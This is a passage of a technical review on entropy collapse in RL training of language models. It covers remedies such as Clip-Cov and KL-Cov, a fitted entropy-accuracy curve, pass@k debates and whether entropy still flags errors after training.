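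Making only one update per batch does not always prevent collapse. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero with either one or eight updates per batch. They used a different model and raised the learning rate for the single-update run, either of which could explain the difference. Both groups still found that single updates improved final accuracy.

The temperature used to sample rollouts also affected entropy in the Skywork tests. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning stalled. A temperature of 1.0 gave a better start. The number of prompts per batch and the number of rollouts per prompt had little effect on entropy.

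There is less evidence about preparing a model before reinforcement learning starts. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train Llama models, the models stopped writing out their reasoning within a few steps. The researchers suggest that such models first need training on examples of reasoning, which would give reinforcement learning useful behaviour to build on. This result doesn't show whether that training would keep entropy from collapsing.

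### Why results for the same remedy differ

Four papers tested Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov against plain GRPO. The table shows the difference in unweighted mean accuracy across each paper's mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Paper | Model | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.8 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | +1.3 | +5.5 | +6.4 |
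| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | – | −1.7 | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +4.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | +4.3 | +5.4 | +5.4 |

Three of the papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 17,000 problems, yet the gain from Clip-Cov ranged from zero to five points. Differences between the baselines probably explain part of this range. Xu and colleagues ran GRPO with eight updates per batch, while Jin and colleagues used four. The extra updates seem to have weakened Xu's baseline, which would leave more room for Clip-Cov to improve on it.

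Some baselines also had poor settings. Xu and colleagues gave their entropy-bonus baseline a fixed weight of 0.01, which had already made entropy explode in two other sets of tests and did so again after about 400 steps. The adaptive rule would have been a stronger baseline.

The same run shows that too much entropy can hurt performance. Its pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 54.9%, compared with 65.6% for GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed. These scores are noisy, however. The run's pass@16 was three points below its pass@8, which is impossible when both come from the same samples, because extra answers can only add solved problems. *CE-GPPO* found a milder problem, with the 7B model's entropy rising early in training without a clear gain in accuracy.

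Nearly all these results come from Qwen models trained on mathematics. Hao and colleagues also report gains with a Llama model on mathematics and a Mistral model on code editing, and Jin and colleagues repeated part of their study with Llama-3.1-8B. Only Cui and colleagues tested these remedies on a model as large as 32 billion parameters. The larger gains they found at that size are encouraging but come from one model and one training set.

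### What developers use in long training runs

Published runs from 2025 and 2026 used no single standard method to keep entropy from collapsing. The *DAPO* team used Clip-Higher for its 32B model. The Skywork developers used the adaptive entropy bonus with a target of 0.2 nats, a temperature of 1.0 and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* combined DAPO's techniques with that penalty and resets. Verma's late-2026 agent was trained with Clip-Cov.

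Other developers change how they manage entropy during training. According to *CE-GPPO*, the report on Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, recommends encouraging exploration early in training and later exploiting what the model has learned. Jin and colleagues describe a method from QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, that switches off updates from wrong answers depending on the current entropy. These updates penalize wrong answers, which tends to raise entropy, so switching them off should lower it. The model's developers evidently needed to lower entropy as well as preserve it.

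## Does low entropy limit how good a model can become?

Low entropy does not set a fixed limit on a model's single-answer accuracy. One model reached about the same accuracy whether training held its entropy near the starting level or let it fall almost to zero. Very low entropy seems to hurt pass@k more, because a model that repeats the same few solutions gains less from extra attempts.

### The curve that suggests a ceiling

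Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy against policy entropy for their 11 base models and found that one formula fitted every run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each run. Entropy can't fall below zero, where $e^H$ is 1, so the maximum accuracy under the formula is $b - a$.

Suppose $a$ is 20 percentage points and $b$ is 65. The formula gives an accuracy of 28.6% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 42.9% at 0.1 nats and 45% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats could then gain only about two more points, however long it continues.

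With only two constants, the curve fit more than 200 measurements. For Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was the same with GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the constants depend on the model and its training data, not on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so developers might be able to predict a large model's final accuracy from runs with smaller ones.

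The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming.

This test is easier than it sounds because most of the accuracy gain comes early. The first 36 steps are 15% of the run, and on average about three-quarters of the gain came in the first 8% of updates. The formula also takes the entropy at each later step as an input, so nobody can use it to forecast accuracy without knowing or assuming how far entropy will fall.

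The exponential shape is also hard to confirm. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at an entropy of 0.37 nats, and between there and zero, $e^H$ is almost a straight line. If a run gained 20 points over that range, the curve and a straight line with the same endpoints would always be less than one point apart. The data show that accuracy rose as entropy fell, but not that the relationship is exponential.

### A derivation of the curve

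Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, offer a theoretical reason for the curve. They start from an objective that rewards right answers and penalises divergence from the original model, with a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing response $y$, and $r(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of every right response grows by the same factor, so right responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the original model.

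The argument then takes three steps:

1. Tan and Hong assume that training moves smoothly from the original model towards this target. The KL divergence between the target and the current model then depends only on their accuracies. If the target is always right and the current accuracy is $R$, the divergence is $-\ln R$.
2. The exponential of that divergence is $1/R$, which is close to $2 - R$ when $R$ is near 1.
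3. A result from Cui and colleagues' theory implies that the divergence is roughly $H - H^*$, where $H^*$ is the target's entropy.

For a single prompt, these steps combine to give

$$R \approx 2 - e^{H - H^*}$$

This has the same form as the fitted curve, with $b = 2$ and $a = e^{-H^*}$.

The derivation applies only when the target is always right and the model is already close to it, but real runs on competition mathematics end far below 100% accuracy. If the target's accuracy is lower, the divergence depends on the square of the remaining gap, and the formula no longer follows. Cui and colleagues also ran their experiments without the penalty that the derivation starts from.

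Even where the derivation holds, a model doesn't need zero entropy to reach its best performance. The formula reaches 100% when $H$ equals $H^*$, which is above zero whenever the target has more than one correct response. A model that chooses with equal probability among five correct solutions has a sequence entropy of 1.61 nats and never makes a mistake.

### Runs that leave the curve

Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the adaptive entropy bonus, using the model's starting entropy as the target. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO.

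These results can be used to check the formula on runs with remedies. The table uses Cui and colleagues' formula, with its constants set so that the curve passes through the start and end of the plain GRPO run. Accuracy is averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and was 20.4% before training.

| Training method | Final entropy | Accuracy on the curve | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 nats | 45% | 45.0% |
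| Clip-Cov | 0.209 nats | 33% | 45.0% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 nats | 25% | 45.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 nats | 5% | 44.0% |

The curve is badly wrong for the three runs with remedies. Without a remedy, learning is the main thing that changes entropy, so entropy and accuracy move together. A remedy also changes entropy directly, so there is no reason to expect a curve fitted to runs without remedies to fit runs with them.

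Jin and colleagues' results are more consistent with the ceiling itself. It is 46.0% for this curve, and none of the 19 variants they trained went above 45.7%. Their experiments therefore show that a model can improve without losing its entropy, but they don't show that keeping entropy lets it improve much further.

Cui and colleagues say the formula describes runs without remedies for entropy loss, and they attribute the ceiling to that loss rather than to reinforcement learning itself. With their remedies, the 32B model's accuracy was about six points higher than with plain GRPO, which suggests that the ceiling can be raised. In the small GSM8K run mentioned earlier, accuracy kept rising after entropy had levelled off, which the formula also can't explain.

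Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. If every gain in accuracy required a loss of entropy, the correlation would be negative on every benchmark. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the correlations were between −0.15 and +0.42 for single answers. For pass@64, all five were positive, from 0.13 to 0.59. The training problems were all mathematical, so the LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval results measure side effects of training.

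### What kind of variety has the model lost?

A model can lose entropy by making fewer kinds of mistake, by settling on one way of wording a solution, or by forgetting a useful method. Yu and colleagues separate these possibilities, starting with a split of sequence entropy by outcome:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{right}, x) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong}, x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $p$ is the probability that a response is correct. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, which is at most 0.69 nats. The other two terms measure the variety among correct responses and among incorrect ones.

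Yu and colleagues then divide the variety among correct responses into differences in strategy and differences in how the model carries out or words the same strategy. They also separate out responses that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Suppose a model is right half the time. Its right responses are spread evenly over two strategies with two wordings each, and its wrong responses are spread evenly over 16 possibilities. The sequence entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 2.77, or 2.77 nats. Training could reduce the entropy to 0.69 nats in very different ways.

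| Result of training | Accuracy | Strategies in right responses | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both strategies, with one wording each | 100% | 2 | 0.69 nats |
| Keeps one strategy, with two wordings | 100% | 1 | 0.69 nats |
| Keeps one right and one wrong response | 50% | 1 | 0.69 nats |

Total entropy doesn't distinguish the three models. The first has lost nothing of mathematical value, the second may struggle if a new problem requires the missing strategy, and the third is no more accurate than before.

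### Six training objectives at two scales

Yu and colleagues applied this analysis to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass through the same 8,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and compared six objectives. Four of them, GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, appeared earlier. The other two are EP-GRPO, which uses token entropy to adjust advantages, and GTPO, which limits the rise in entropy that comes from penalising confident responses.

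To measure the variety of strategies, they sampled responses to 200 fixed problems and grouped the valid solutions by core method, and people audited the grouping. The effective number of strategies is the exponential of the entropy over these groups, so three strategies with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 2.2. "Strategies kept" in the table is this number as a percentage of its value before training. Accuracy is measured on the single answer from greedy decoding.

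| Model and objective | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B, DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| 3B, Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| 3B, KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| 3B, EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
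| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 72.8% | – | 93.5% |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| 7B, EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its accuracy still reached 61.0% and 71.0% at the two sizes, less than three points below GRPO's. But it also had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes.

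Entropy did not predict accuracy across the six objectives. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest average on five mathematics benchmarks, 27.8%. At 7 billion, KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.7%. These averages are noisy, because solving one more problem on either AIME competition adds 0.7 points to the average.

The share of strategies kept correlated more strongly with pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the six smaller models and 1.00 for the five larger ones that have a pass@64 score. But excluding GTPO, the pass@64 scores at each size differ by less than 2.5 points, and Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

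Every trained model lost some variety in its strategies, although the 3-billion-parameter model trained with EP-GRPO lost only 0.1%. Wrong responses generally had higher token entropy than right ones, so some of the entropy that training removes may have been of little use.

The 7B Clip-Cov run's accuracy collapsed late in training, and the run has no pass@64 score. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout failed, GRPO's advantages were mostly zero and Clip-Cov rarely acted on any tokens, so the model had little training signal to help it recover. The table shows the checkpoint from before the collapse.

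The study used one random seed per objective, so each row comes from a single run. Another seed could change the order of objectives with similar scores or avoid the Clip-Cov failure. Both models come from the same family, and other models may not lose variety in the same way.

### Lowering entropy on purpose

Training that only reduces entropy can raise a model's accuracy almost as much as rewarding right answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to become more certain without checking whether their answers were right. This suggests that entropy is not a resource a model must conserve, because if it were, such training should be harmful.

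Their simplest method samples one response per problem and trains the model to reduce that response's token entropies. A second method uses reinforcement learning, with the negative sum of a response's token entropies as its reward. If one response's token entropies total 30 nats and another's total 50, the first gets the higher reward, even if its answer is wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and a related model on 25,000 programming problems. The table shows averages over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

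| Training | Checks answers? | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Direct entropy reduction | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Entropy as the reward | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |

The reinforcement learning runs had some outside guidance, because Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop them.

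As with random rewards, lower entropy can help only if a model's preferred answers are usually right. Suppose the most common answer is right on 55% of a set of problems, but the model gives it only part of the time. Concentrating all the probability on that answer would raise accuracy to 55%, but it would also remove any right answers that the model gave less often. Training that only lowers entropy is therefore limited by the accuracy of the model's most common answers, although the limit isn't exact, since an update on one problem also affects others. Rewards for correctness can go further, because they can strengthen a right answer that starts out rare.

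The method did much less for a model with weaker mathematical skills. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewards for right answers raised average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 25.6%, while the three versions of entropy reduction reached only 19.9% to 20.5%. The method also barely helped on a task in which a model predicts a person's values from statements about them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and 66.0% to 66.3% after. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence reflects broad assumptions from its training data, which may not suit an individual.

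Reducing entropy over meanings can also improve accuracy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* trained models to lower their semantic entropy on questions without known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.7% to 51.6%.

Other researchers suspected that Qwen models had seen the test problems, so gains from training without checked answers could come from recalling memorised solutions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains after about ten updates on a single unlabelled example, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data that excluded test material. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain every gain of this kind.

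Lower entropy may not cause every gain. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates a result in which training only to raise entropy improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. If both raising and lowering entropy can help, part of the improvement probably comes from something else, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually makes the model collapse, whereas their own method was stable on large datasets.

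They also tried reducing entropy without training. At each step, their program adjusted the model's raw scores for possible next tokens until the entropy reached a set minimum, then sampled as usual. On the hardest tasks in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 4.6% to 10.7%, above the 9.2% of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. These three scores are close to multiples of 1/65. If there were 65 tasks, Qwen solved four more with the method than without it, and one more than GPT-4o, which is weak evidence of an advantage.

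### Do trained models solve anything new?

Entropy reduction can only strengthen answers that the model already tends to give. Some researchers argue that current reinforcement learning has a similar limit, even when a program checks the answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts, a 32B model scored about nine points higher on the Minerva mathematics benchmark before RLVR than after it.

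This reversal can happen because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 11%, and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

A similar change appeared during one of the training runs. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 declined.

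Limited sampling can explain why RLVR rarely discovers a solution that the model almost never writes. A solution with a probability of 0.1% has about a 0.8% chance of appearing in eight rollouts, so the checker can rarely reward it. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k.

To test whether lower entropy was responsible, they also raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the original model at a temperature of 0.6. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the original's, so they conclude that reduced entropy explains only part of the loss. This test can't rule out a larger role for lost variety, because a higher temperature adds randomness at every token and may not restore a strategy that training has nearly removed.

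The limit seems to come from RLVR rather than the size of the network. A 7B model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its original version at every k. This training, called distillation, gives the smaller model examples of solutions it might never have found by sampling.

Critics question whether pass@k measures reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) revisit the pass@k experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that RLVR favours correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, and conclude that training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

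Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read each model's responses to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems for the original model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the original model had valid reasoning on five of six problems. They saw the same reversal in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although they checked few problems by hand.

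Common benchmarks also leave little room for a trained model to show new abilities. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) reports that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. On such tests, a trained model can do little better than match the base models when each gets many attempts per problem, even if it has learned something new.

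The ProRL paper reports that a model trained for longer, with periodic resets of the reference model, solved tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues mostly studied shorter runs and left open whether more training could change their result.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the outcome also depended on the benchmark. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, was 68.4% before training, 71.3% after GRPO and 75.8% after Clip-Cov, which kept entropy much higher. On the programming and instruction-following benchmarks, the original model averaged 55.3%, and all 19 variants trained on mathematics scored lower. With more than 64 attempts, the original model could still overtake the trained ones on mathematics.

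These experiments mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, while the strongest systems of 2026 have solved problems that no person had. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). Such results are hard to reconcile with a low general ceiling on what language models can do. But they don't isolate the effect of entropy, because these systems also differ from the smaller models in size, training data and the amount of computation they use on each problem. A direct test would train two copies of a strong model identically, except for preserving entropy in one, and compare how many new problems each solves with the same number of attempts.

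## Is entropy still a usable sign of error after reinforcement learning?

Wrong answers still tend to have higher entropy than right ones after reinforcement learning, so entropy is still somewhat useful as a warning sign. But the gap becomes much smaller in absolute terms, and a threshold chosen before training may flag nothing afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

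Entropy-based detectors work only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Training that raises certainty everywhere could erase that difference, or it could lower all the entropy values without changing their order. AUROC measures only the order, while expected calibration error measures how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. To calculate it, answers are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and accuracy are averaged, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and right on 60% of them, that group's gap is 0.30.

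### Earlier signs of lost calibration

The concern is older than RLVR. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence that standard reinforcement learning erodes calibration. Training a model to be an assistant can also narrow its output, as it did in the largest models that Cao and colleagues tested.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the broadest comparison of models before and after such training. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version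 fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Their explanation starts with the log loss, which pretraining minimises. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% but that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability slightly would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning doesn't minimise the log loss, so there is no similar reason to expect it to correct overconfidence.

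### Right and wrong answers before and after GRPO

Jin and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right answers generally had a higher average. GRPO raised the average for both and narrowed the gap.

They repeated the training with an entropy bonus of weight 0.001 or 0.002, and with a weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy. Overconfidence and entropy collapse were both worst with the negative weight, followed by plain GRPO, then 0.001 and 0.002. This supports a link between the two, but four runs can't show that low entropy causes overconfidence. The paper also doesn't report AUROC.

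Detectors that compare several samples may also have less variation to use, because the variety of word sequences in the responses closely followed entropy in the same four settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The entropy of the prompt is not a good substitute, because its correlation with accuracy averaged only 0.07 on three mathematics benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues found that, after training, failed rollouts had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints they compared. Hard questions alone could produce this result, since they cause both more failures and more uncertainty. They therefore compared failed and successful rollouts on the same questions, using the 40 to 57 questions at each endpoint that had at least eight of each. Failed rollouts still had higher entropy at all 12 endpoints, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded equality at ten. The two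 exceptions were models trained with GTPO, the objective that had driven entropy close to zero.

This comparison leaves out questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. On some of these questions the model repeats the same error, which is the kind entropy is least able to detect, so the result may overstate how well a detector would work in practice.

### A smaller gap can still rank answers

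The two findings are compatible because Jin and colleagues looked at the difference in entropy between right and wrong answers, while Yu and colleagues looked at the ratio. The table uses invented numbers to show how the difference can shrink while the ratio grows. In this example, average token entropy follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, with a standard deviation of 0.15 nats before training and 0.02 afterwards.

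| Invented case | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 nats | 0.55 nats | 0.15 nats | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| After training, case A | 0.04 nats | 0.06 nats | 0.02 nats | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| After training, case B | 0.04 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.01 nats | 1.25 | 0.64 |

Before reinforcement learning, an entropy threshold of 0.475 nats flags 69% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. Afterward, the same threshold flags almost no answers in either case. In case A, lowering it to 0.05 nats restores the original performance. In case B, entropy has lost some of its ability to separate wrong answers from right ones, so no threshold can restore the original performance.

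Which case is closer to reality depends on how much the values vary within each kind of answer, so AUROC is a more direct test. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC for Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO, with thinking mode switched off. The confidence score was the probability of the response, probably normalised by length, because its average of 0.88 to 0.98 during training is too high for a product of hundreds of token probabilities.

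| Benchmark | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.743 | 0.726 | 0.075 | 0.054 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.750 | 0.736 | 0.461 | 0.370 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.796 | 0.742 | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.832 | 0.850 | 0.204 | 0.160 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.329 | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.311 | 0.263 |

(The paper prints 0.796 for the first mean and 0.248 for the last, which don't match its own benchmark scores.)

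AUROC fell on four of the five benchmarks, but only by 0.027 on average, so the score kept most of its ability to rank answers. The change on any single AIME or AMC set is uncertain because these sets are small.

Calibration error fell on every benchmark, although the paper describes calibration as degrading. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which brought it closer to the model's high confidence. The paper bases its claim of degradation on a separate measure of overconfidence, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. According to the printed formula, this measure is one part of the calibration error and can't exceed it, yet after training it does. The code may average over only the overconfident groups, in which case the two metrics measure different things.

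A detector needs its threshold set again after each round of training. The Calibrated Entropy Score of Villani and colleagues has an advantage here because it converts entropies to percentiles of a reference distribution. Collecting new reference answers from the trained model would put the scores back on a useful scale, but it couldn't restore the ranking if wrong answers no longer tended to have higher entropy than correct ones.

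### How the advantage formula can produce overconfidence

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident when they predict events that depend partly on chance. In their task, the model states the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

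Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the rollouts in a group predict 80% while the other half predict 90%. If the event happens, the bolder prediction earns 0.118 more. If it doesn't, the bolder prediction earns 0.693 less. On average, the difference is

$$0.8 \times 0.118 - 0.2 \times 0.693 \approx -0.044$$

so the accurate prediction of 80% does better. But after division by the standard deviation, the bolder prediction has an advantage of +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training pushes the model towards 90%. The division has removed the information that the occasional loss is much larger than the usual gain.

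In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to 1% and 99%. Qwen3-4B, trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, had a calibration error of 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 when advantages were not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. AUROC was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it, so standard GRPO made the model badly overconfident but only slightly worse at ranking outcomes. Clipping made no systematic difference.

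This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to ordinary RLVR. When each problem has a fixed right answer, all the rollouts in a group are scored against that answer, and the division mainly changes how much weight each problem gets. A simpler cause may be enough in that setting. If a model can't distinguish the problems where its most likely answer is wrong from those where it is right, it earns the most reward by always giving that answer, and its samples then agree even when the answer is wrong.

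Under such a reward, a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets as much reward as one that puts it all on a single correct response. Ma, Wen and colleagues' stronger claim, that the best policy always puts all its probability on one response, is therefore incorrect.

### When the reasoning varies but the answer does not

Reasoning models raise a further problem, because the uncertainty may be in the chain of thought instead of the answer. Suppose a model generates chains of 2,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.02 nats per token. The sequence entropy is then about 40 nats, so two samples will almost never be identical. But if every chain ends in the same answer, the semantic entropy of the final answers is zero.

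Entropy measured only on the answer tokens can be low even when the answer is wrong, because the model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes it. Damani and colleagues tested a related score, the average probability of the answer tokens, after training Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the score had an AUROC of 0.72 but a calibration error of 0.36. Accuracy was 63%, which implies that the answer tokens had an average probability of about 99%. The score still ranked answers fairly well, but it greatly overstated the chance that they were correct.

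On mathematics, entropy's AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper doesn't report the AUROC before reinforcement learning, so the low value may come from the format of the answers rather than from the training.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes methods that measure uncertainty earlier in the response. Some add up token entropy along the chain of thought, while others give more weight to tokens that matter to the final answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.749, which suggests that a score covering the whole response can still give some indication of error on mathematics, although their model wasn't using its thinking mode.

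Chain-of-thought reasoning also affects calibration even without reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in other answers. Some loss of entropy would improve calibration in this case. They suggest that reasoning disrupts calibration because the model can't predict its likely answers before it starts to write. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5 models that learned to do this more easily were better calibrated.

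*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. When Qwen3-1.7B answered trivia questions directly, AUROC was 0.694 for mean token entropy and 0.699 for semantic entropy. On programming, mean token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.552. The model solved only about 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning, so its AUROCs there mean little. The paper concludes that each method's usefulness depends on the task and on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

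None of these studies tested token or semantic entropy on the leading reasoning models of late 2026. Villani and colleagues tested models as capable as GPT-4.1, but no reasoning models. Limited access to token probabilities is one obstacle. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which links longer reasoning budgets to overconfidence, argues for measuring stated confidence instead. But semantic entropy needs only repeated answers, so limited access doesn't fully explain the lack of tests.

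### Rewards that train calibration

Developers can also add calibration to the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01.

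If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the model does best by stating $q = p$, and its average reward is then $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model still gains by finding better answers. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this gain. An answer with an even chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 the model would get for giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

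*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the RLCR reward in terms of a system that shows an answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches a target $t$. The system scores $1 - t$ for showing a right answer, $-t$ for showing a wrong one and zero for abstaining. Adding up this score over all targets from 0 to 1 gives half the RLCR reward, so training with RLCR gives every target equal weight.

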